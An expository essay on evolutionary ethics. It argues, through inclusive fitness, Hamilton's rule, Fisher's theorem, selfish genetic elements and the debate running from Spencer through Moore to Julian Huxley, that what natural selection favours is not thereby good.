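# Why what natural selection favours is not thereby good

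## Natural selection, inclusive fitness and the senses of "good"

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that lead to more copies of themselves become more common. It explains why living things look so well designed, and since Darwin's time people have asked whether we can also learn something from it about what is good. Some philosophers and biologists have found moral guidance in evolution. Others see only a mechanical sorting of genes, and a few see something close to evil. The dispute belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. The central issue is an inference people often make without noticing, from the fact that something spreads to the judgement that it deserves to spread.

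A worker honeybee dies when she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her body as she pulls away. People have long admired this. Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian (2025), in *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, cite the Roman poet Virgil, whose bees expose their bodies in war for their king (actually a queen) and "seek a glorious death". They add that observers over the centuries studied the hive mostly for rules about human society and much less to learn how it worked. The evolutionary biologist George Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, uses Donald Campbell's term "normative biologism" for this habit, and describes more recent naturalists who drew a moral lesson from the self-sacrifice of worker bees.

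Biologists can now explain why a honeybee dies when it stings. Genes for the barbed sting left more copies of themselves, through the bee's relatives, than rival genes did. We need to know what this long competition was before we can judge whether winning it makes the trait good, as an admirer of the bee might conclude.

### How selection works

Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some of the variation passes from parents to offspring, and that the variants differ in how many offspring they leave. Suppose the birds in a wood wake at different hours, partly because of their genes, and the early risers find more worms and raise more chicks. The next generation will then contain a larger share of early risers.

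Williams, who gave the example of the early bird, distinguishes events from the record of them. One bird getting a worm that another misses is an event. It matters to the evolution of birds only if it changes the frequency of genes in the population, which is the record. If some birds woke early merely because they nested beside a noisy road, they would still get the worms, but their chicks would not inherit a tendency to wake early, and the population would stay as it was.

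Small differences in reproduction compound quickly. If carriers of a variant each leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, in an organism that reproduces by simple copying, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. A variant that starts in 1 per cent of the population will be in a little over half of it after fifty generations and in more than 99 per cent after a hundred. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the variant is useful to the world, pleasant to have or admirable. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about rattlesnakes in *An Alien God*, on the site Read the Sequences. Rattles became common because the genes that build them ended up in more snakes, not because an outside force picked the helpful genes.

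In biology, an organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Health and strength contribute to fitness only where they lead to more offspring.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The bee is a puzzle on this definition. A gene that makes its bearer die ought to vanish, and the mathematical models of selection available in the early 1960s could account for almost no trait that harmed the individual who had it. Parental care was the exception, since fitness is measured in offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, noticed that the explanation for parental care also applies to care for siblings. A parent's care helps to spread a gene for caring because each child has a one-half chance of carrying that gene, and a full brother or sister has the same chance.

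Relatedness, *r*, is the degree to which two individuals share genes by descent. Hamilton used it to define inclusive fitness, which is an organism's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, with each effect on a relative weighted by *r*. The calculation starts with the adult offspring an organism actually produces, subtracts those it owes to its neighbours' help, and adds back those it lost through their harm. It then adds the organism's effects on the reproduction of others, counting harm as negative and multiplying each effect by *r*. The subtraction prevents double counting. If a bird survives because its brother called out a warning, the chicks it later raises count, at half value, towards the caller's inclusive fitness and not the survivor's.

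Hamilton's rule follows in a few steps. Let an act cost the actor *c* units of expected offspring and bring a relative *b* units. The actor's genes lose *c*. Of the relative's gain, the part *rb* goes to copies of the actor's own genes, and the remainder, (1 − *r*)*b*, goes to other genes, in the proportions in which the population already contains them. That remainder can slow a change in gene frequencies but cannot reverse its direction. The direction depends on *rb* − *c*, and so selection favours helping when

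*rb* > *c*.

In Hamilton's model world, where genes strictly determine behaviour, nobody would die for one other person, but anyone would die to save "more than two brothers", more than four half-brothers, or more than eight first cousins. The model assumes weak selection and organisms that mate at random and reproduce once. When Hamilton extended the principle to animals in general, he called his own statement of it unrigorous. Biologists still disagree about whether selection maximises inclusive fitness, or anything at all.

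Williams illustrates the rule with a family tree. He picks one female and asks how great a risk of death selection would favour her taking to save her father. He assumes that the man is certainly her father, that the two have equal prospects of future reproduction, that he will die unless she acts, and that she will surely save him if she does. The benefit is then his expected future reproduction, and the cost is hers multiplied by *p*, her chance of dying. Because their prospects are equal, the rule becomes 0.5 > *p*, so selection favours any risk below one half. For her nephew the limit is one quarter.

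| Relative | Relatedness | Gain needed per unit lost | Limit of risk on Williams's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father, child, full sibling | 1/2 | more than 2 | 1/2 |
| Nephew, half-sibling | 1/4 | more than 4 | 1/4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | more than 8 | 1/8 |
| Unrelated stranger | 0 | no gain is enough | 0 |

These limits depend on the assumptions. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the man is her father, and he is otherwise no relation, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If he can expect a tenth as many offspring as she can, it falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Williams remarks that an adolescent girl and her mother past the menopause are equally related to each other, yet it makes evolutionary sense to be more generous to the girl. For a mother who will have no more children and gives no further help to her kin, the limit is zero.

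Williams calls one of these figures "the maximally tolerable risk", and he writes of the benefit that would "justify" giving food to a nephew instead of a daughter. A reader could easily take such phrases for advice. Williams warned that his talk of how an individual ought to treat her father was not literal, and that he meant how one could expect her to react to the cues that normally go with fatherhood. No wild animal knows anything about coefficients of relatedness. Hamilton was usually careful too. In his companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), he wrote only that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to relatedness. But he headed that passage "Valuation of the Welfare of Relatives", and the rule counts offspring, not welfare, which is how well a life goes for the creature living it.

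### Four uses of "good"

Someone who calls the barbed sting good could mean at least four things.

People who call the honeybee's suicidal sting good could mean that it is good at spreading genes. In a passage of *On the Origin of Species* reproduced by Darwin Online, Charles Darwin argued that if stinging was useful to the community, it would "fulfill all the requirements of natural selection" even if it killed some of the insects that used it. *Appetite for self-destruction*, a study of suicidal defence in stingless bees, gives the modern condition that self-sacrifice must raise a worker's inclusive fitness by more than non-suicidal ways of defending the nest. The honeybee's torn-off sting has clear advantages as a weapon, since it delivers more venom, gives off an alarm scent and can keep pulsating long after the bee has left it. Other stinging bees, such as bumblebees, lack the anatomy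 that makes the sting tear away, according to *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period*.

Whether a worker's sacrifice passes this test depends partly on how bees inherit their genes and how many males the queen mates with. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs and have a single set of genes, so all of one male's sperm are identical. Sisters with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from their mother, which makes their relatedness 3/4. If the queen mates with *n* males who father equal shares of her daughters, Hamilton's formula gives an average relatedness of 1/4 + 1/(2*n*). He used an estimate of eight mates for the honeybee, which gives 5/16. The gain to sisters needed to offset one unit of a worker's loss therefore rises from about 1.3 units with a single mate to 3.2 with eight. Workers hardly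 reproduce anyway, so they have little to lose and their sacrifice may still pass the test. The number of mates can affect whether selection favours the sacrifice, but it would not lessen anyone's admiration for a bee that died defending her home.

They could also mean that the sting is good for the bee. In this sense the answer is the opposite, because using the sting kills her. If bees are sentient, that is, able to have experiences that feel good or bad, the injury may also hurt. If they are not, it is doubtful whether anything is good or bad for a bee in the sense that matters to ethics, though stinging still ends her life. Some biologists treat the whole colony as a single superorganism, but on that view the sting is good for the colony rather than for the individual bee.

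A living thing can also be good as a member of its kind. Joseph Millum's *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (2006) sets out this idea, developed by the philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot, in order to criticise it. Thompson and Foot start from sentences like "the worker bee has a sting", which describe a form of life and allow for exceptions. Lacking a sting is a defect in a worker bee but not in a wolf. Foot adds that the feature must play a part in the creature's development, self-maintenance or reproduction, so a heart that pumped silently would not be defective. By this standard, neither the barbed sting nor the bee that dies using it is defective.

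The last possibility is the moral praise people give a soldier who dies for others, and it is hard to see how a bee could earn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes biological altruism, which raises another's reproductive fitness, from psychological altruism, which involves caring about others and helping them for their own sake. The bee's sacrifice is biological altruism whether or not anything goes on in her mind. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, thought that applying moral terms to the struggles of lower animals was unjustified anthropomorphism. If he was right, no moral verdict applies to the sting.

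The verdicts differ further if a worker has a smooth sting, which she can draw out and use again. She is better off than her sisters, at least when a bear attacks, because she can sting it and survive. But she is defective as a worker honeybee. Her genes may spread faster or slower than theirs, depending on how much the loss of venom and alarm scent harms the colony, and only observation could settle which. She has done nothing morally wrong by surviving.

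People can also morally praise behaviour that selection weeds out. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive*, a paper on self-sacrifice in a parasitic wasp, mentions an adult who cannot swim but jumps into a river to save an unrelated child. The attempt lowers the rescuer's own fitness, and the stranger's row in the table above has a zero. Most people would call the attempt brave, perhaps foolish, and would think worse of a bystander who stayed on the bank because the child was unrelated.

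### From what spreads to what ought to be

Inclusive fitness is a selection criterion, a property by which a process in fact sorts variants. A sieve sorts grains by size, but falling through it doesn't make a grain better than those that stay. A standard of goodness is a measure by which things deserve to be judged better or worse, and it gives someone a reason to act. The same property could serve as both. A dog breeder who keeps the gentlest puppies sorts by something she also has reason to want. But her reason comes from what gentle dogs are like to live with, and sorting by gentleness doesn't add to it.

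The vocabulary of evolution makes it easy to confuse what selection favours with what is good. In his 1893 lecture on evolution and ethics, Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who publicly defended Darwin's theory, blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest". He said that "fittest" suggests "best", and that about "best" there "hangs a moral flavour". He had already complained in an 1890 letter, quoted in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, that the phrase had done much harm. His counterexample in the letter was that selection may work towards degradation, as it has in epizoa, the parasites that live on the outside of other animals. A parasite can be very fit even though it has lost organs its ancestors used.

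People who confuse what natural selection favours with what is good miss a point of logic usually credited to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Statements about what is the case do not by themselves entail statements about what ought to be the case, which philosophers call the is–ought gap. A valid argument for an "ought" needs an "ought", or some other evaluative claim, among its premises.

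The argument about the bee starts from the premise that the barbed sting spread because it left more copies of its genes, and concludes that the sting is good. Adding the premise that whatever leaves more copies of its genes is good makes the argument valid, but no study of bees could establish that premise. Hume's point shows that the argument needs the added premise, not that the premise is false. G. E. Moore's better-known charge of a "naturalistic fallacy" is a separate objection about what the word "good" means.

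The gap between facts and moral conclusions affects kind conclusions as well as harsh ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics* illustrates this with two arguments about starvation. One, in the manner of the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, moves from the survival of the fittest to a duty not to help a starving man who is old, ill and poor. The other, which Darwin could have accepted, moves from the misery of a starving child's parents to a duty to feed the child. Both lack a moral premise. Most readers will accept the premise required for the second argument and reject the one required for the first, but that is a moral judgement which neither argument justifies. Likewise, the argument that selection is bad because it produces enormous suffering depends on the premise that suffering is bad, even if few people would want to deny it.

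Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes such premises true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. For a realist, pointless suffering could be bad even if every creature that evolved were indifferent to it. Those who reject realism may say that moral standards depend on the attitudes of the beings who hold them, or that there are no moral truths. Both realists and those who reject realism can accept the is–ought gap.

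The main views on whether selection favours the good differ in where they look for a premise linking the two. Spencer held that evolution moves towards the better, so its direction shows what we should support. Foot looked for the standard in the kind of living thing being judged. With the philosopher Peter Geach, she said that humans need virtues as bees need stings. *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness* (Levy, 2009) explains that she counted moral defect as a form of natural defect. Yudkowsky finds no standard in the process. He says that genes that replicate more become more frequent, "like water flowing downhill, and equally benevolent". Williams thinks "indifferent" is too mild a word for the process. He calls it grossly immoral for the results it systematically produces, as a pacifist calls war immoral, and does not suppose that anyone intended them.

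## Whether natural selection aims at anything

People who treat fitness as a standard of goodness often suppose that evolution exists to produce fit organisms, so an animal with many descendants is fulfilling its purpose. Biologists rarely say this, but many describe natural selection as a process of optimisation, and they have good grounds for doing so.

### Why biologists speak of optimisation

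The lens, iris and retina of an eye form an image together but are of little use separately. Chance would almost never put such parts together at once. Selection can build them up because each small improvement spreads through the population and later ones add to it. Yudkowsky stresses how blind the process is, but he writes in *An Alien God* on Read the Sequences that evolution is closer to God than to "pure random entropy".

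Biologists can also predict traits by asking what would maximise fitness. Suppose that *n* female parasitic wasps lay their eggs in one place, and that the young mate with each other there before the daughters fly off. A mother's sons then compete with their brothers for a limited number of mates, so extra sons add few grandchildren. In 1967 Hamilton calculated the share of sons that gives a mother the most grandchildren when all the other mothers produce that same share. It is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which is a quarter for two mothers, 45 per cent for ten, and close to half when there are many. A lone mother should produce only enough sons to fertilise their sisters. Inbreeding in wasps lowers these figures slightly. In the laboratory, females of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lay a larger share of sons when more of them share the hosts, roughly in line with the formula.

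The biologists Stuart West and Andy Gardner rely on successes like this when they argue that selection produces organisms that appear designed to maximise their inclusive fitness. They prefer inclusive fitness to other candidates because it counts only the effects an organism causes, which are the only ones its traits can control. Alan Grafen has tried to give the idea a mathematical foundation by proving links between the equations for changing gene frequencies and an imaginary decision problem in which each organism picks the trait that maximises its inclusive fitness. If every organism has the best trait available, selection changes no gene frequencies and no available mutant can spread. If some organisms come closer to the best than others, their genes become more common.

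An engineer would still find faults in the results. Yudkowsky's example is the human retina, which has its nerves in front of its light-sensitive cells and a blind spot where the nerves leave the eye, whereas octopuses have the cells in front. No single mutation could both turn our retina round and reroute the nerves, and an animal with the change half made would be blind. Selection can therefore leave a population stuck with a design that is better than slight variations on it but worse than one that would take many changes to reach.

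When biologists talk about optimisation, they tend to mix up two habits that the philosopher Samir Okasha separates: treating an organism as an agent with a goal and treating "Mother Nature" as one. The wasp predictions assume only that a wasp acts as if it wanted grandchildren, so they would be just as accurate if selection had no goal.

### Fisher's theorem and a falling average

People who think that selection improves populations often appeal to the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In modern terms, it equates the rate at which selection raises a population's average fitness with its additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the average effects of individual genes. A variance can't be negative, because it is an average of squared numbers, so Fisher seems to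 have proved that average fitness never falls.

George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection covers only part of the change in average fitness, the part that comes directly from shifts in gene frequencies while each gene's average effect on fitness stays the same. Fisher attributed the rest to the environment, which for him included the other members of the population. If they come to harm one another more, average fitness can fall while the theorem remains true.

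In a small model, each individual meets one partner at random and either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parent did. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator has 3*p* offspring on average and a defector has 1 + 4*p*. The defector's advantage, 1 + *p*, is always positive, so defection spreads from any starting point. As it spreads, the population average, 1 + 3*p* − *p*², keeps falling, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

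| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Nearly 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Fisher's theorem holds at every step of this decline. If cooperators start at 90 per cent, their share falls to about 84 per cent in the next generation, because defectors had more offspring. If both types still did as well as before, average fitness would rise from 2.89 to 3.00. That gain of 0.11 is the variance in fitness, 0.325, divided by the original average, which is the form the theorem takes when generations don't overlap. But everyone now meets more defectors, so average fitness falls to 2.82, even though selection favoured the fitter type. If defectors who met each other had 0.9 offspring each instead of 1, the population would eventually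 shrink towards extinction, with selection favouring defection throughout.

The outcome depends on who meets whom. Suppose that each individual has a chance *r* of meeting a copy of itself and otherwise meets a partner at random. Once *r* is above one half, cooperators do better at every frequency and the average rises. An experiment with Indian meal moth larvae, which eat one another, supports the general idea. In *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour* (2021), biologists varied how far the insects could disperse, and the larvae that evolved with more limited dispersal were less cannibalistic. So selection can produce behaviour that looks kinder, but a change in how far larvae travel is enough to alter it.

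### A gene that spreads by cheating

Defectors in the model have more offspring than cooperators, but some genes spread without giving their carriers that advantage. Some house mice carry a block of linked genes called the *t*-haplotype. A gene that a male carries in one copy normally ends up in half his sperm, but the *t*-haplotype ends up in 85 to 95 per cent of them, according to the biologist Barry Sinervo's lecture notes, *Levels of Selection* (1997). In the case he describes, males with two copies are sterile.

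A rough calculation shows how many males this can make sterile. It assumes a large population that mates at random, in which *t* does females no harm and males with one copy pass it to 90 per cent of their sperm. While *t* is rare, its frequency grows by a factor of about 1.4 each generation. It stops spreading when the losses through sterile males balance the gains through biased sperm. This happens at a frequency of 80 per cent, given by 2*m* − 1, where *m* is the share of a single-copy male's sperm that carry *t*. By then, selection would have made the gene so common that 0.8², or 64 per cent, of males had two copies and were sterile.

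Wild mice carry *t* at much lower frequencies than simple models like this one predict. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1962 that small breeding groups die out when all their males are sterile, and their copies of *t* are lost. Sinervo concludes that the gene spreads regardless of the individual's fitness and considerably lowers the average fitness of males.

Okasha thinks it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits have evolved towards the same end, a condition he calls unity of purpose. A male mouse with one copy of *t* fails this condition because some of his genes work against the rest of his genome. Thomas Scott and West argued from models in 2019 that the more a cheating gene damages its carrier, the more strongly selection favours genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress it. If they are right, organisms will usually look unified, but because the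 other genes outnumber the cheating gene, not because selection favours the organism itself.

### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Biologists have argued most fiercely over whether inclusive fitness is what selection maximises. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, who had done much to popularise Hamilton's work, attacked the theory in *Nature*. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply. In 2013 Nowak and Wilson, with the mathematician Benjamin Allen, objected mainly that Hamilton's calculation adds and subtracts offspring according to who caused them, when often nobody can divide the credit that way.

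In the cooperation model, cooperating reduces an individual's offspring by 2 if the partner cooperates (3 instead of 5) and by 1 if the partner defects (0 instead of 1), so there is no single cost to put into Hamilton's rule. Defenders of the theory can use statistical averages for the cost and the benefit, which makes the rule hold under very general conditions, but these averages shift as cooperators become rarer. Allen, Nowak and Wilson object that such a rule only redescribes a change someone has already measured. Defenders reply that it still usefully separates the causes of the change, and that simple addition is a good approximation when mutations have small effects, as many do.

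Even a correct rule for the direction of change would not show that organisms end up maximising anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch made this point in 2016 about Fisher's theorem and Grafen's links, arguing that neither establishes that populations generally move towards a maximum or come to rest at one. He suggested looking for maximisation principles that hold under particular conditions, and checking whether those conditions held when a given trait evolved. In the same year Okasha and Johannes Martens showed, for simple two-player games, that the statistical version of Hamilton's rule can be true even when the organisms that evolve do not behave as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness.

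The two sides have since moved closer. Samuel Levin and Grafen accepted in 2019 that nobody has a fully general proof, and defended inclusive fitness as an approximation that is indispensable for studying animal behaviour. That seems a fair defence of a research method, since a biologist can use an approximation for wasps and drop it for mice with the *t*-haplotype. But someone who believes that fitness is the purpose of life would find it harder to drop that belief whenever payoffs aren't additive.

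### Foxes, rabbits and Wade's beetles

Yudkowsky points out that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Genes that make foxes better at catching rabbits become more common among foxes, while genes that make rabbits better at evading foxes become more common among rabbits. He compares this to a toaster with one part that gets electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away, which nobody would design. If the success of a fox's genes were the purpose of evolution, the success of a rabbit's genes would have an equal claim to be its purpose, and any particular chase can serve only one of them.

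Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and other biologists once thought natural selection would lead predators to limit their own breeding, since groups that did so would not run out of prey and would outlast groups that did not. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains why such restraint is possible but difficult to evolve. Foxes that breed freely will eat the rabbits that restrained foxes leave. By Hamilton's rule, restraint can spread only if neighbouring foxes are closely enough related.

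He gives figures from a simulation in which altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3 per cent and purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as purely selfish ones. Groups have 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of those who die. Under these conditions altruists and selfish individuals coexist. If groups have 50 members, or if altruism lowers fitness by 6 per cent, selfishness takes over entirely.

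For *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), the biologist Michael Wade imposed selection between groups of flour beetles in the laboratory. He kept many separate populations and every 37 days founded new ones from those with the most adults in one set of lines, and from those with the fewest in another. Yudkowsky writes that adults in the second set evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". He uses this result as a lesson in wishful thinking, because one might have hoped that the beetles would breed less instead.

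The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked up the paper and could not find this result. In Wade's table of averages, adults from the low lines ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults from the control populations, and Carlsmith saw nothing about female larvae.

Yudkowsky is right about the averages, but Wade also found that the low populations differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits he measured. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade concludes that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". Cannibalism was therefore one response among several, and these results don't support Yudkowsky's detail about females. The populations that laid fewer eggs even came close to the restrained breeding that Yudkowsky denied had occurred. A weaker version of his broader warning still holds. Wade selected for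 few adults, so any heritable trait that kept numbers down could spread, whether or not anyone would find it attractive.

The control populations, which Wade did not select as groups, are more direct evidence against the idea that selection works for the good of a population. Ordinary selection among the individuals within them cut their average size from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine intervals. The groups Wade did select still responded strongly. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Wade's student Charles Goodnight later reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. Researchers still disagree about how often group selection matters in the wild. In the laboratory, Wade himself decided whether large or small groups would found the next generation.

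### What organisms pursue

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argued that the organisms selection produces don't aim at fitness either. Organisms execute adaptations, which means they do what made their ancestors fit, whether or not it makes them fit now.

A reed warbler will wear itself out feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. In its ancestors' nests, a gaping mouth nearly always belonged to the bird's own young, and birds that fed it left more descendants. The warbler inherits this feeding response and has no further goal of raising its own offspring that could make it stop.

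Humans can think about their inclusive fitness, but hardly anyone organises a life around it. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines people who do. They would use contraception only where it helped them reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became bad for reproduction. A woman past the menopause would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself. These people would eat even without a separate desire for food, because they would know that they could have no more children if they starved.

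Yudkowsky argues that the order in which brains evolved explains why selection did not produce people like that. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. No early animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and have young in summer. But it could learn to get more of whatever tasted good, so genes that made the right foods taste good spread. When our ancestors began to reason, they used it to get the things they already liked. Rebuilding the system around fitness would have required many changes at once, as well as knowledge that biologists have acquired only in the last century. This account is more a plausible reconstruction than a tested history, but contraception is hard to explain if people were pursuing fitness all along.

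Some anthropologists answer that people in small traditional societies often behave in ways that raise their fitness, and that biologists can predict much of what they do by assuming this. They may be right, but in surroundings like those of our ancestors, people who simply carry out their adaptations will often look like people pursuing fitness. The two groups would behave differently when the surroundings change.

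Biologists define altruism without reference to motives, which has some odd consequences. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, complains that by biologists' definitions a loving mother who sacrifices herself for her children acts selfishly, while an addict who starves her children to pay her dealer is an altruist, since she lowers her own fitness and raises a stranger's. The loving mother wants her children to be well, and she need not want fitness at all, even though fitness explains why mothers like her are common.

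It is inaccurate to say that a mother's love was selected "for fitness". Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, calls this a confusion and finds it among philosophers who ask whether our moral sense evolved to track truth or to promote fitness. All selection favours the fitter organisms, so the phrase doesn't distinguish one trait from another or explain why any of them was favoured. To ask what a trait was selected for is to ask which of its effects raised our ancestors' fitness. Eyes raised it by giving information about the shapes, colours and distances of things, and a mother's love presumably raised it by making her children more likely to grow up.

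Biologists may yet settle the argument over inclusive fitness in Grafen's favour by proving that every population moves towards the highest inclusive fitness open to it. Inclusive fitness would then be the one quantity that selection maximises, but it would still be only a selection criterion, and would give nobody a reason to pursue it. A real planner behind the process would not by itself provide a reason either. A couple may have a son so that someone will take over the farm. Their purpose is real and explains why he exists, but he can still reasonably ask why he should be a farmer.

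## The view that evolution points towards the better

The best-known defenders of evolutionary ethics claim that evolution as a whole has led towards things worth having, such as fuller lives and peaceful societies, so we can tell from its direction what to support. They don't claim that a trait is good merely because the genes for it spread. A more recent version replaces the claim about direction with the claim that evolution gave us a concern for our communities that we are justified in acting on.

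### Spencer's argument from more life

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", but he praised cooperation in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He used "evolution" to mean much more than natural selection. He thought that solar systems, animals and societies all develop from simple, uniform states into complex, varied ones, and that animals can pass on habits they acquire during their lives.

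In the third chapter of *The Data of Ethics*, "Good and Bad Conduct", Spencer starts from ordinary uses of "good". A good knife cuts and a good house gives shelter, so we call things good when they serve their ends well. He thinks we judge conduct the same way, by how well it serves three kinds of end. We tell someone who crosses a road through dangerous traffic that he shouldn't have risked his life. We call a mother good if she looks after her children's bodies and minds. We keep our strongest praise for people who help others to live, for instance by nursing the sick or defending someone under threat.

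According to Spencer, evolution improves conduct towards all three ends. More evolved animals live longer and do more with their lives, which he calls the length and breadth of life, and are better at raising young who can do the same. Once people are numerous and have to live close together, their conduct can evolve further only if they stop damaging one another's lives. The previous chapter, *The Evolution of Conduct*, ends with the claim that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more industrial, and comes to rely on cooperation and mutual aid. Spencer concludes that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct, and that the best conduct produces the fullest life for oneself, one's children and everyone else at once.

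Spencer sees that this argument assumes life is worth having. If life were a misfortune, we ought to blame people for prolonging it, and he asks whether evolution has "been a mistake". He answers that pessimists and optimists both think life is good only if it brings more pleasant than painful feeling, but disagree about whether it does. To show how much depends on feeling, he imagines that cuts and bruises were pleasant and left people fitter for work, or that having one's pocket picked made one happy and improved one's prospects. He thinks nobody would then condemn assault or theft.

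The argument is that more evolved conduct produces more life, life is pleasant on balance, and pleasure is what makes anything good, so more evolved conduct is better. This is much stronger than the argument about the bee's sting, because it has an evaluative premise and so avoids the problem of Hume's gap. But it also depends on a factual premise that many biologists and philosophers deny, that the lives evolution produces contain more pleasure than pain.

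### Sidgwick and Moore on Spencer

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already examined appeals to nature in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He asked what the advice to live according to nature could rule out, since every impulse we have is in some sense natural. If "natural" means common, or early in our history, the advice favours the wrong things. We admire the love of knowledge and enthusiastic philanthropy, yet both are rarer than impulses we think lower, and they appeared later. Sidgwick saw no reason to consider the usual more natural than the exceptional, or the old more natural than the new. In later editions he also rejected the idea that preserving life is the ultimate end. He said that if all life were as undesirable as the worst parts of his own, he would think it bad to preserve it.

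His former student G. E. Moore made the attack famous. *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), takes Spencer as its main example, though Moore admits that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would have been a clearer one. Moore found two different views in *The Data of Ethics*. At the end of its second chapter, Spencer writes as if he had shown that conduct is better the more evolved it is, though he had tried to show only that some conduct is more evolved than other conduct. In the third chapter, he makes everything depend on pleasure. Moore thought the idea that "better" means "more evolved" had influenced Spencer without his noticing, and that this explained why Spencer left out the most important step of the proof.

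Moore also objected that the argument from pleasure doesn't work even if life is pleasant. Spencer seems to think that conduct is better if it produces more life and life contains a surplus of pleasure. If 1,000 people live in one valley, each with 10 units more pleasure than pain, and 5,000 live in another, each with a surplus of 1 unit, the second valley has five times as many lives but half the total surplus. Anyone who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself must prefer the first valley, but Spencer's two conditions favour the second. He must therefore either value the quantity of life for its own sake, which he hasn't argued for, or show that more evolved conduct always brings more pleasure, which Moore called an "extremely difficult generalisation". If Spencer could establish it, evolution would be a useful guide to pleasure, but pleasure would still be what made the conduct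 good.

Moore shared T. H. Huxley's complaint about the phrase "survival of the fittest", which means only that those fittest to survive do so. If the earth gradually cooled, a species that we think far lower than ourselves might outlive us, and the same theory would explain that outcome. Huxley had used a similar example in his lecture ten years earlier. Moore also mentioned the belief that "higher races" outlive lower ones, which people of his time illustrated with Europeans and Native Americans. He commented, apparently ironically, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

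The cooling earth also shows why it is a mistake to treat evolution as a law of nature that we should respect. Natural selection is a law in the sense that certain results follow whenever certain conditions hold. The development of humans from simpler animals is a historical event that depended on the conditions at the time. Under other conditions the same law would produce simpler animals from complex ones, or make humans extinct. Moore suspected that people respect evolution because they think of it as a law, and that they respect the law more because they associate it with a process they already admire.

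### Has evolution been progress?

Moore accepted some connections between evolution and ethics, and said it may be true that living things have on the whole become better. But someone who believes this has already compared earlier and later creatures by some standard, and has to use that standard again before drawing any practical conclusion. Suppose humans are better than their ancestors of five million years ago. They have language, and they are also capable of organised war. We can't infer from their overall improvement which of these changes to take further. We have to judge each change, and once we have done that, we no longer need to know which way evolution was going.

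Being more evolved may also regularly accompany being better, as a high temperature accompanies many infections. Doctors can treat a high temperature as a sign of infection because they have checked thermometer readings against other ways of telling who is infected. Similarly, we would have to know which things are good, and compare them with the things that are more evolved, before we could treat one as a sign of the other. Moore doubted that anyone who had done this would still need the sign. He was more willing to accept a third claim, that we can learn from evolutionary theory what we are able to achieve and by what means. He called this role "humble, ancillary", and it leaves the choice of ends entirely to ethics.

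The chapter *Evolutionary Ethics in the Twentieth Century* (1999) reports that the biologist Julian Huxley defended evolutionary ethics in Oxford forty years after *Principia Ethica*, although philosophers usually think Moore had put an end to it. Huxley spoke in the same lecture series in which his grandfather T. H. Huxley had urged people to resist the process of evolution. The chapter quotes a description of Julian Huxley as the Herbert Spencer of twentieth-century Darwinism.

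Huxley knew more biology than Spencer and was more careful about what had improved. He recognised that evolution does not improve every lineage, since most become specialised for one way of life and then stay much the same or die out. He defined progress as a rise in the highest level that any living thing has reached in controlling its environment and being independent of it. Warm blood, for example, lets an animal stay active in the cold, and a large brain lets it deal with situations its ancestors never met. Huxley thought that only humans could now take this process further, and that they could do so much faster through culture than through genes. He concluded that it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake, to respect individuals and help them develop fully, and to build societies that make both easier.

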